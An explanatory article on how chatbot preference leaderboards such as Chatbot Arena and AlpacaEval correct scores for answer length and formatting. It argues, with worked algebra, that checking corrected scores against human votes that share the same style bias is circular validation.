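# How to validate length- and style-corrected chatbot preference scores when human votes share the bias

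## Preference scores, style bias and the need for validation

Preference-based evaluation ranks chatbots using many thousands of judgments, made by people or by another language model, about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It is useful because many requests, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key that a program could check, as a multiple-choice question does. Older automatic measures score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered them ineffective for such open questions.

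Voters are known to favor long, heavily formatted answers, and a developer can make a model's answers longer without making them any better. Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, two widely used rankings, therefore offer a statistical correction. A model's *raw score* is its rating or win rate computed from the unadjusted preferences. Its *corrected score* is the same number after an adjustment for *style*, meaning the measurable presentation of an answer, such as its length, bold text, lists and headers. The corrected score should reflect *substance*, meaning what an answer says and does, including whether it is correct and complete. Checking whether it does requires comparing it with an outside measure.

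### From votes to ratings

Researchers from UC Berkeley's SkyLab opened Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible don't affect the ranking. By 21 August 2026, the text leaderboard was based on more than 7.9 million votes across 394 models, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a report on the rankings by the Iranian news agency Mehr News.

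In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons over grades because they reasoned that a large crowd of strangers will never share one grading standard, but each person can say which of two answers they like better. Later evidence supports this reasoning. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because people's idea of an acceptable answer had changed. But their comparisons were stable in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner.

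The simplest summary of such votes is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. A model with 60 wins and 40 losses has a win rate of 60%. The win rate depends on the opponents, so 60% against strong models is a better result than 60% against weak ones. Arena does not aim to give every model the same opponents. Chiang and colleagues explain that it concentrates votes on pairs of similar strength, where the order is hardest to settle.

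The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each competitor a single strength, *u*, and tying the chance of a win to the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

The difference u_A − u_B is the *log-odds* of a win for A, the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Equal strengths give log-odds of zero and a 50% chance. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, so a model that wins half its battles against strong opponents ends up above one that wins half against weak opponents. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that adding the same constant to every strength changes none of the probabilities, because only the differences matter. A leaderboard can therefore set its average at 1,000 or any other number.

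Leaderboards also stretch the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran its own small version of Chatbot Arena in October 2026, and the two highest raw ratings in its first round were 1,182 and 1,161. Multiplying the 21-point gap by the natural logarithm of 10 and dividing by 400 gives log-odds of about 0.121. Raising e to that power gives odds of 1.13 to 1, so the higher-rated model should get about 53% of the votes between the two (1.13 divided by 2.13). With a gap of 100 points, it should get about 64%.

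Gaps this small are normal at the top. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, lists the ten leading models on Arena's text leaderboard with scores between 1,501 and 1,527 in the last full week of November 2026. With that gap, the first model should beat the tenth in only about 54% of votes. When scores are this close, a modest advantage unrelated to substance could easily change the ranking.

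The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one consistent order exists, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. In its plain form, it also uses only the winner of each battle, so a vote for a correct proof and a vote for an attractive bulleted list raise a rating by the same amount.

### Judge models and AlpacaEval

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect. Zheng and colleagues proposed a substitute called a *judge model*, a language model that receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In their 2023 tests, GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

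AlpacaEval builds its ranking on this idea. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The benchmark has a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demonstration. The model under evaluation answers each one, and so does a *baseline*, an opponent that is the same for every model (GPT-4 Turbo at the time). A judge model, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's. The order of the answers is randomised because judge models often favour whichever comes first. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give 60%. A baseline matched against itself scores 50% by construction. Because every model faces the same opponent on the same instructions, the raw results are comparable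 without a Bradley-Terry model.

A developer can run AlpacaEval in an afternoon while a model is still in training. Developers cannot use Arena votes this way, so AlpacaEval's value depends on how well it substitutes for them.

### When a preference for length is a bias

In the first round of Huang and colleagues' study, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes (votes that named a winner) between answers of different lengths. It won 57% when the two lengths were close and 81% when the gap was widest.

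That figure alone does not show bias, because longer answers may be better. A reply that works through a calculation is longer than one that only states the result, and a reader may have good reason to prefer it. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to grade quality, contains an extreme case. In its original material, the answer constructed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A perfect judge of quality would have chosen the longer answer in almost every pair, and a tally of votes by length would have made that judge look biased toward length.

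A preference for longer answers is a *length bias* when it persists without any gain in substance. *Style bias* extends the idea to formatting. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French government's chatbot arena, notes that some users may not read both answers carefully and may instead go by length, tone or formatting. It adds that this is difficult to separate from what users truly prefer.

Experimenters can separate them by padding an answer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version above the original in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Newer judge models vary, so anyone who uses one has to test that particular model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o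 was close to neutral and Claude slightly favoured the unpadded ones, while all five correctly preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was a truncated copy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judge models on one set of questions and warns against generalising from it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found that when human annotators called a tie and the judge model did not, the model picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

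The evidence for Arena's own voters is less direct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate in which a language model applying the rule "prefer the longer answer" matched 57.1% of the human choices in a set of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Longer answers therefore tended to win, though the link was weaker than in the October 2026 votes, and the figure again doesn't show how much of their advantage came from better quality.

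### What a correction tries to do

A raw preference score combines style and substance in one number. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang try to separate them. They illustrate the aim with two imaginary models. One is terse but writes correct code and accurate answers, while the other is weaker on correctness but produces long, flowery, beautifully formatted text.

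Their method, *style control*, records how much the two answers in each battle differed in length and formatting, then fits a regression that explains the votes using both those differences and the models' strengths. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the regression attributes part of each long answer's win to length, and the ranking uses only the part attributed to the models. Dubois and colleagues used a similar regression to build a *length-controlled win rate* for AlpacaEval. It estimates how often the judge model would have preferred a model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's.

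Style correction can nearly eliminate the gap between two models. The two models with raw ratings of 1,182 and 1,161 had corrected scores of 1,094 and 1,095. Arena publishes its text leaderboard with and without style control, and has shown the corrected version by default since May 2025.

A correction can change a ranking without improving it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality may rise together, as when a model writes out its reasoning. A correction that attributed the whole effect of length to style would penalize models for including useful explanations.

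### Validation and its usual yardstick

To *validate* a measure is to gather evidence that it measures what its makers intend. A common way is to compare it with a *criterion*, an outside measure of the same thing. A new blood test for a disease, for instance, has to agree with an established diagnosis. Doctors call the best practicable criterion a *gold standard*, though even a gold standard can be wrong. In language technology, the criterion is most often a set of human judgments, as *AutoMetrics* (2025) notes.

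Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard "for assessing human preferences", which limits the claim to preferences. If a judge model's raw score is meant to predict what people will prefer, it should be checked against their votes. A corrected score has a different purpose, since it is supposed to exclude part of what influences those votes.

The customary measure of agreement between two rankings is the *Spearman rank correlation*, written ρ. It discards the scores and keeps only the places. A value of 1 means that both rankings have the same order, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that the places show no tendency to rise or fall together. With *n* models and no ties,

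ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two have traded places, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. Dubois and colleagues chose ranks because a win rate, which cannot pass 100%, and an Arena rating do not rise in a straight line together.

A high ρ can be due to chance when only a few models are compared. Huang and colleagues put the threshold for ten models at about 0.65. When many models are ranked, ρ also depends little on the order of the top models. Reversing the top three in a ranking of 38 still leaves ρ at 0.999.

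Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena on 38 models. The Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled win rate. The typical disagreement in rank (the square root of the average squared difference) fell from nearly four places to a little over two. They offered this as evidence that the corrected score represents human judgment better. They also found that telling a model to write at length inflated its win rate less after the correction.

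Their criterion, however, was Arena's ranking before Arena had any style control. Dubois and colleagues called Arena a "silver standard" and wrote that it likely still contains biases, because internet users may attend to surface features more than to qualities such as factuality. The original AlpacaEval had left length uncorrected because its developers had seen similar biases in people. The comparison is therefore between length-adjusted verdicts from a judge model and unadjusted human votes. If voters reward length for its own sake, a score with exactly the voters' length bias will match their ranking better than a score with none, other things being equal.

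## What a corrected score claims to measure

Choosing a criterion for a corrected score requires knowing what quantity the correction estimates. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena both use logistic regression, which also underlies the Bradley-Terry model, and add terms for the style of the two answers. The calculation is fairly simple, but the result is harder to interpret, and the two projects describe it differently.

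### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge model prefers the answer of model *m* to that of the baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

P(m preferred) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t), turns log-odds into a probability, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula. Inside the brackets are three terms.

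The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline.

In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. The term divides Δ by *s*, the standard deviation of these differences, and then applies tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so once an answer is far longer than its rival, more words hardly change the prediction. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly length is linked to the judge's preference for this model.

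The baseline may be much better at, say, coding than at other tasks, and the instruction term accounts for this. In that term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much the model's advantage varies with that difficulty. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γ_x once, from all the models together, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the old scores unchanged. Because each model has its own φ, two models can receive different corrections for the same extra length. A mild penalty on large values of φ makes the regression attribute a model's poor results to the model term first and to length only afterwards.

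The correction itself consists of deleting the length term and averaging what remains over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

In an invented example, the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × −0.76, or −0.61, so the predicted log-odds are −0.41 and the predicted win rate is 40%. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the predicted win rate is 55%.

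On the March 2024 leaderboard, correcting for length raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Its answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were over a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Proprietary models generally rose, and the models that fell most were open ones trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

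### Arena's style control

Li and colleagues introduced style control in August 2024 on the blog of LMSYS, the research organization that then ran Chatbot Arena. Their regression is

P(A beats B) = logistic( X·β + Z·γ )

X is a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. Multiplying X by the list of strengths β gives β_A − β_B, so the first term is the plain Bradley-Terry difference. Z holds the differences between the two answers in length, measured in tokens (the word pieces that language models process), and in the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. γ holds the style coefficients. The regression fits β and γ together, and Arena then ranks the models by β alone.

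Each style difference is a proportion of the two responses' combined total. For length, it is (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the responses are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The regression then uses these values in standard deviations. Each style coefficient γ is the same for all models, unlike AlpacaEval's φ.

The original version of LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* reports a length coefficient of 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer therefore had about 1.28 times the odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 56%. Lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) mattered far less. But the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out of the regression. Presumably answers with lists also tend to be long, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists includes part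 of the effect of length. A style coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

The coefficient also depends on the voters. In the first round of the small arena that Huang and colleagues ran in October 2026, list items (0.294) and bold text (0.223) had larger coefficients than length (0.169). In the second round, length had the largest coefficient (0.394) and bold text had one near zero. These estimates are rough because the rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, but they are a reason not to assume that 0.249 holds for all voters.

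In 2024, the correction reshuffled the models just below the top:

| Model | Overall rank, raw → corrected | Rank on hard prompts, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS also wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose "substantially", but its own overall table does not support this. The team opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini did so well and Claude so badly when people's experience suggested otherwise, and the new ranking was closer to that experience. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows how much style had shaped the impressions of people who follow the leaderboard.

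Arena has used style control by default since May 2025, but its leaderboard for answers built on web search is now an exception. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the team returned that leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

### How a correction reverses a ranking

Suppose model B leads model A by 0.30 log-odds in the raw ratings, so it should win 1/(1 + e^−0.30), or 57%, of the votes between them. Suppose also that B's answers are typically 1.5 standard deviations longer than A's, that their formatting is similar, and that the length coefficient is 0.249.

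Length then accounts for 1.5 × 0.249, or about 0.37, of B's log-odds. Subtracting it from 0.30 leaves about −0.07. At equal length, B is expected to get 48% of the votes, so A now ranks first. On Arena's scale, B goes from 52 points ahead to 13 points behind. The order flips once B's answers are more than 1.2 standard deviations longer than A's, because 1.2 × 0.249 is about 0.30.

Arena's regression estimates all the strengths and style coefficients jointly, from battles with many opponents and many different length gaps, rather than subtracting a correction from a finished raw rating. The real change would therefore differ somewhat from this sum, but the example shows how the result depends on γ. With a coefficient of 0.15, B would have kept a lead of about 0.08, with no change in either model's answers.

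### Mediator or confounder

Dubois and colleagues say that their approach was inspired by methods for estimating the *controlled direct effect*, a term from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if something were changed. The term applies when a cause affects an outcome partly through a *mediator*, a factor that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Here the cause is the model that answers a prompt, the mediator is the length of the answer, and the outcome is the vote.

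Let Y(m, ℓ) be the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) that model *m* would get against the baseline if its answer were longer than the baseline's by ℓ. The controlled direct effect of using *m* instead of another model *a* is the difference between their average results with ℓ held at the same value for both:

CDE(ℓ) = E[Y(m, ℓ)] − E[Y(a, ℓ)]

AlpacaEval's version sets ℓ to zero and uses the baseline as *a*. The baseline wins half the time against itself, so a length-controlled win rate of 55% corresponds to a direct effect of 5 percentage points. The raw win rate corresponds to the *total effect*, in which each model writes at its usual length. A model that beats the baseline only by writing more has a positive total effect and a direct effect of zero.

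Li and colleagues describe length as a *confounder*. Severity of illness is a confounder, for example, when a hospital gives a new drug mainly to its sickest patients. It affects both who gets the drug and who dies, so a simple comparison of death rates makes the drug look worse than it is. Adjusting for severity removes that error.

In Chatbot Arena, the model determines the answer's length, so length belongs on the path from model to vote. It cannot influence which model the visitor gets, as a confounder would, because the site chooses both models before either writes an answer. Dubois and colleagues also place length on the path from model to vote, although they too use the word "confounder" elsewhere in their paper. Li and colleagues concede that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

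Treating length as a confounder or as a mediator leads to different interpretations of a corrected score. If length were a confounder, the raw score would be a biased measure of the models, and the correction would remove the bias. Li and colleagues claim something like this when they write that the adjusted coefficients are "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". If length is a mediator, the raw score is a fair estimate of how often people preferred one model's answers as written, and the corrected score estimates something else. Preferring the corrected score then requires a reason that statistics can't supply. Dubois and colleagues give theirs by calling length an "undesirable" mediator.

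Other adjustments are easier to defend. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary one-model chats, found that these votes favored the answer on the left, and added a term to correct for this. The website decides which answer goes on the left, and no one thinks an answer's position makes it better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* lists loading time with length and formatting among the "confounding factors" in the company's own chatbot ranking. The case for correcting for loading time is less clear, because it depends partly on servers but matters to people waiting for answers. The case for correcting for length is the least clear of the three, because deciding how much to say is part of answering a question.

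Written-out reasoning, an example from Li and colleagues, can confound the estimated link between length and votes because it can influence both. Whether the regression still recovers the direct effect depends on further assumptions.

### Three readings of a corrected score

Even a perfectly estimated direct effect can be interpreted in at least three ways, and each interpretation needs a different criterion.

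The most literal claim is about *preference at equal style*, meaning how often voters would choose a model's answer if both answers had the same length and formatting. Huang and colleagues interpret their corrected ratings as expected vote shares under this condition. The suitable test is to make the answers equal in style and ask people to vote again. For example, an experimenter could condense long answers, expand short ones, and show voters a version chosen at random. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting.

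Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ran something close to such a test. They had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions under three prompts: one asking for brief answers, one for detailed answers, and a "quality enhancement" prompt asking for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People and a GPT-4 judge compared these with GPT-4's ordinary answers. They also compared them with new reference answers, again by GPT-4, from the same band of length (0–200 words, 200–400 and so on up to 1,000). The win rates, in percent, were:

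| Prompt | People, ordinary reference | Judge, ordinary reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues compared the length-controlled win rates with the first column, found gaps of 24, 7 and 17 points, and concluded that the length-controlled win rate has inherent problems. But the people in that column judged answers of unequal length, so the length-controlled win rate is supposed to differ from their verdicts. The last column is a fairer comparison because people there saw length-matched references, and the gaps shrink to about 6, 2 and 10 points. The correction still has a problem, because it ranked the quality-enhancement answers below the detailed ones, while the people in the last column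 preferred the quality-enhancement answers by a wider margin.

The match was approximate because two answers in the 0–200 band can differ severalfold in length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a reference written to a word limit may be worse than one written freely. The experiment also covers only one model under three prompts, which is too little to validate a leaderboard, but its design is still the right one for testing this reading.

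A second, much stronger reading is that the corrected score measures *substance alone*. The title of Li and colleagues' post and their phrase about intrinsic ability both suggest this reading. But if two answers have the same length and formatting, and one contains a false statement that most voters don't notice, the votes will split about evenly and the corrected score will reproduce that split. Adjusting the score for length, headers, bold text and lists also doesn't remove the effects of confident wording, flattery and humor. Testing this reading requires either expert grades for correctness and completeness or prompts whose answers a program can check.

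Adding more features to the regression can remove substance from the score as well as style. Arena's researchers have since developed a "sentiment control" for emotionally expressive answers, and LMArena described this kind of work as splitting preference into components such as tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance. Someone who asks for a letter of condolence, however, is asking for a certain tone, so removing tone from the score would remove part of what that person wanted.

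The third reading is *preference on reflection*, which is what users would choose after reading both answers carefully, checking the claims and trying to use the advice. This is probably what most people want from a ranking when they pick a chatbot. Style counts here to the extent that it helps the reader. Neither formula measures this preference, because both use votes cast at the moment of comparison, and removing the influence of length from a hasty vote doesn't make it a considered one. Measuring it requires later evidence of whether people completed the task they brought to the chatbot and whether they were still satisfied.

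### A proof, a padded answer and a table

The three readings agree for some answers but not for others. Suppose one model answers a question correctly in 80 words and another takes 240 words to say the same thing three times. At equal style the two would tie, and their substance is the same. On reflection, though, users would probably prefer the short one because it saves them time. A perfect correction removes the padded answer's advantage but doesn't penalize it, because once the length term is deleted, extra words have no effect on the score.

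Suppose a student asks for a proof, and one model gives all the steps while the other gives the main idea and says the rest follows easily. On the first reading, it is hard even to say what is being compared, because nobody can cut the proof to the sketch's length without turning it into a sketch, and expanding the sketch would mean either padding it or supplying the missing steps. The regression still produces a number by applying the average link between length and votes across all battles. If most of those battles were about travel plans and emails, the proof loses credit at a rate learned mostly from them. On the second reading, the full proof is better, because an expert grader would mark the sketch down as incomplete. On the third reading, the result depends on the student. One who has to learn the technique needs the steps, but one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true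 may prefer the sketch.

In the third case, a user asks for the average rent in six cities over four years. One model puts the 24 figures in a table and the other puts the same figures in a paragraph. If substance is what an answer says apart from its presentation, the two answers are equal, and they would also tie if both used a table. But a reader looking up one city in one year will be faster and make fewer mistakes with the table. The table gets credit for this only under the third reading.

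The four features in Z in Arena's original regression do not include tables, so voters' liking for the table would mostly end up in β, as if it were part of the model's substance. If the model had used a bulleted list instead, the regression would have attributed some of that liking to style. In practice, the boundary between style and substance in a corrected score depends on which features someone decided to count.

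### Is length bias or information?

The argument for treating length as bias is that a developer can make a model's answers longer with a single instruction. Dubois and colleagues add that people usually think of an evaluation as measuring the model, so a ranking that changes with one line in the prompt is measuring the wrong thing. Long answers also take more time to read, which someone comparing two answers to an idle question may barely notice.

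Hu and colleagues reply that length is only an outward sign of something people reasonably want. They split the quality of an answer into two parts. *Desirability* covers traits like correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, which they assume don't depend on length. *Information mass* is how much information the answer contains, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the question), and it grows with length. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two.

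Hu and colleagues tested each part by changing GPT-4's answers and having a GPT-4 judge compare them with the originals. Answers repeated three times, which added words but no information, won less than half the time. So did answers filled with broad, unrelated detail. When the prompts changed only how much an answer covered, and not its desirability, detailed answers beat the originals and concise ones lost. They conclude that length influences the verdict mainly by adding information.

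This is good evidence that the GPT-4 judge doesn't prefer an answer just because it has more words. It is weaker evidence about other judges, since GPT-4 was the only one in Zheng and colleagues' padding test that usually didn't favor the padded answer. Conditional entropy, the measure of information, also doesn't distinguish facts the reader needs from facts they don't, so a detailed answer can have a high information mass and still waste the reader's time. Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers within the same band of length, so that no model can gain simply by writing more.

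The value of extra information also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect people to want a fuller answer when they ask for something to be explained "like I'm five", whereas a direct reply will do when they ask what gives garlic its spice. They studied reward models, which learn from human choices to score answers and are then used to help train chatbots. An ordinary reward model picked the answer that people had preferred in 62.2% of test pairs, while two versions trained to ignore length did so in 59.1% and 57.9%. Bu and colleagues attribute the drop to removing the influence of length from every query, including those where that influence was legitimate.

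Their breakdown of the errors seems to support this. Among the pairs they call length-sensitive, the failure rate rose from 19% to about 45% when the models ignored length, while among the length-neutral pairs it fell from 64% to under 40%. However, they sorted the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer answer, not by what the query asked for. A model that favors longer answers will do well on pairs where the longer answer won and badly on the rest, whatever the queries were. The overall loss of accuracy is also ambiguous. If people sometimes chose long answers merely for being long, a model that ignored length would correctly disagree with them more often.

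The distinction between the two kinds of query is still sound, but neither standard correction accounts for it. Arena's length coefficient is the same for every model and prompt within a fit. AlpacaEval's varies by model but not by instruction, because its instruction term covers only difficulty. The explanation for a five-year-old and the question about garlic therefore receive the same correction for a given difference in length. Bu and colleagues' alternative is a reward model that estimates from the prompt how much length should count. Its accuracy was 63.2%, slightly above the ordinary model's. However, it learned from the same kind of human choices, so it would also learn to reward length on any type of question where people habitually choose the longer answer without good reason.

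## When agreement with human votes is circular

Validation is *circular* when the criterion shares the bias that the correction should remove, or when the criterion depends on the score under test. A reward model trained on people's choices, for example, scores better for reproducing their biases if it is also tested on people's choices. Validation can overrate corrected scores in the same way. Circular validation takes four forms.

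When a preference score and the human votes used to validate it are biased in the same direction, part of their agreement comes from the shared bias. Two bathroom scales that both add 5% to everyone's weight agree perfectly, even though both are wrong. Any comparison between a judge model and raw Arena votes carries this risk, because both tend to favor long answers.

With a *shared correction*, researchers apply the same adjustment to the score and to the criterion. If the adjustment wrongly removes credit for completeness, it does so in both, so they can still agree.

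*Tuning to the criterion* means fitting a score to the criterion, or picking the version that matches it best, and then citing the match as evidence.

In a *validation chain*, researchers check a new measure against an established one, which others checked against an older one. An error in the oldest measure can pass down the whole chain, and each step can add new errors.

When validation is circular, agreement with human votes is weaker evidence for the score than it appears, though the score may still be right. If the score and the votes share a bias, simple algebra shows how much weaker.

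### Why the closest match can be a biased score

Suppose each chatbot has a level of substance, Q, and a level of style, S, which are uncorrelated across chatbots and each have a variance of 1. The score under test is Q + aS and the criterion is Q + bS, where *a* is the weight of style in the score and *b* is its weight in the human votes. A weight of 0 means style has no influence, and a weight of 1 means it counts as much as substance.

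The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two quantities is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here the covariance is 1 from the two Q terms plus *ab* from the two S terms, and the variances are 1 + a² and 1 + b². Therefore

correlation = (1 + ab) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

The formula is easier to picture as two arrows. Both extend 1 unit along a substance axis, but one rises *a* units along a style axis and the other rises *b*. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way, at *a* = *b*. If the voters have any style bias, the score that agrees best with them is therefore also biased.

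Now let the raw score have a = 1, and let a perfect correction bring *a* down to 0:

| Voters' lean on style (b) | Correlation of raw score (a = 1) | Correlation of fully corrected score (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.981 |
| 0.41 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.707 |

If the voters' lean toward style is 0.2, removing all the style from the score raises its correlation with their votes from 0.832 to 0.981. If the lean is 0.5, the same correction lowers the correlation from 0.949 to 0.894. The correction raises the correlation only when the lean is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. This is because the raw score's arrow points up at 45 degrees and the corrected score's arrow lies flat, so the corrected score is closer to the voters' arrow only if that arrow rises by less than 22.5 degrees, which has a tangent of about 0.41.

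When b = 0.5, the correction raises the score's correlation with substance, Q, from 0.707 to 1, but lowers its agreement with the votes. A developer who judged the scores by agreement alone would reject the corrected one, even though it measures substance better.

A rise in agreement can also mislead. With *b* = 0.5, any correction that leaves *a* between 0.14 and 1 raises the correlation with human votes, and the correlation is highest at *a* = 0.5, where half the bias remains. With *b* = 0.2, a correction can overshoot to *a* = −0.2, so that style counts against a model, and still raise the correlation from the raw score's 0.832 to 0.923.

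These are Pearson correlations, but leaderboard comparisons usually report Spearman's. If substance and style both follow a bell curve, one correlation increases whenever the other does, so the same conclusions hold.

Substance and style probably aren't uncorrelated in practice, since a developer who is good at one may also be good at the other. If their correlation is *r*, the formula becomes

correlation = (1 + ab + r(a + b)) / √((1 + a² + 2ra)(1 + b² + 2rb))

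The maximum is still at *a* = *b*. With *r* = 0.5, the break-even point moves only slightly, to 0.37, but the correlation changes less. It rises from 0.933 to 0.988 for *b* = 0.2 and falls from 0.982 to 0.945 for *b* = 0.5. Changes that small are hard to detect with a few dozen models. A real correction may remove some substance as well as style, which the formula doesn't account for because it sets *a* to zero.

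Votes are also noisy. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 public Arena votes with random ones. Two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking, though these models had appeared in few battles. Careful people disagree too. When four students with clear instructions and unlimited time compared essays on open questions, their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to modestly above it.

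Random error in the criterion lowers the correlations of the raw and corrected scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is higher, but random error in the score can. If the score's error has variance s², the score matches the votes best at a = b(1 + s²), where it gives style more weight than the voters do. This is because the style term gives a noisy score an extra signal that it shares with the votes. With b = 0.3 and no error in the score, removing all style raises the correlation from 0.88 to 0.96. With s² = 1, removing it lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.68.

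### AlpacaEval's rise from 0.94 to 0.98

AlpacaEval's length correction raised its Spearman correlation with raw Arena votes from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. In the formula, reducing *a* can improve the match only if *a* was greater than *b*. The rise is therefore evidence that the GPT-4 judge gave more weight to length than Arena's voters did.

Dubois and colleagues give some independent reason to believe this. They report that AlpacaEval's use as a public leaderboard showed that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

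The rise doesn't show that the corrected score is free of style bias. If 0.94 and 0.98 are treated as Pearson correlations, very different situations fit them equally well:

| Voters' lean (b) | Judge's lean before correction (a) | Judge's lean after correction (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | −0.20 or 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0 or 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.27 or 0.78 |

The same two numbers could come from a perfect correction, one that overshoots and penalizes long answers, or one that leaves three-quarters of the bias in place. Telling these apart requires knowing *b*, which the comparison with Arena doesn't provide.

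Dubois and colleagues were fairly open about this when they called Arena a "silver standard". But their paper aims both to estimate the judge's preference at equal length and to represent human judgments better, and these aims can conflict. A score with exactly the same length bias as the voters would be ideal for representing their judgments, but it would not estimate preference at equal length.

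The size of the rise is also uncertain. The researchers compared the two correlations with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much a result varies. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The usual cutoff is 5%, so the paper's closing remark that the correlation "increases significantly" is a little too strong.

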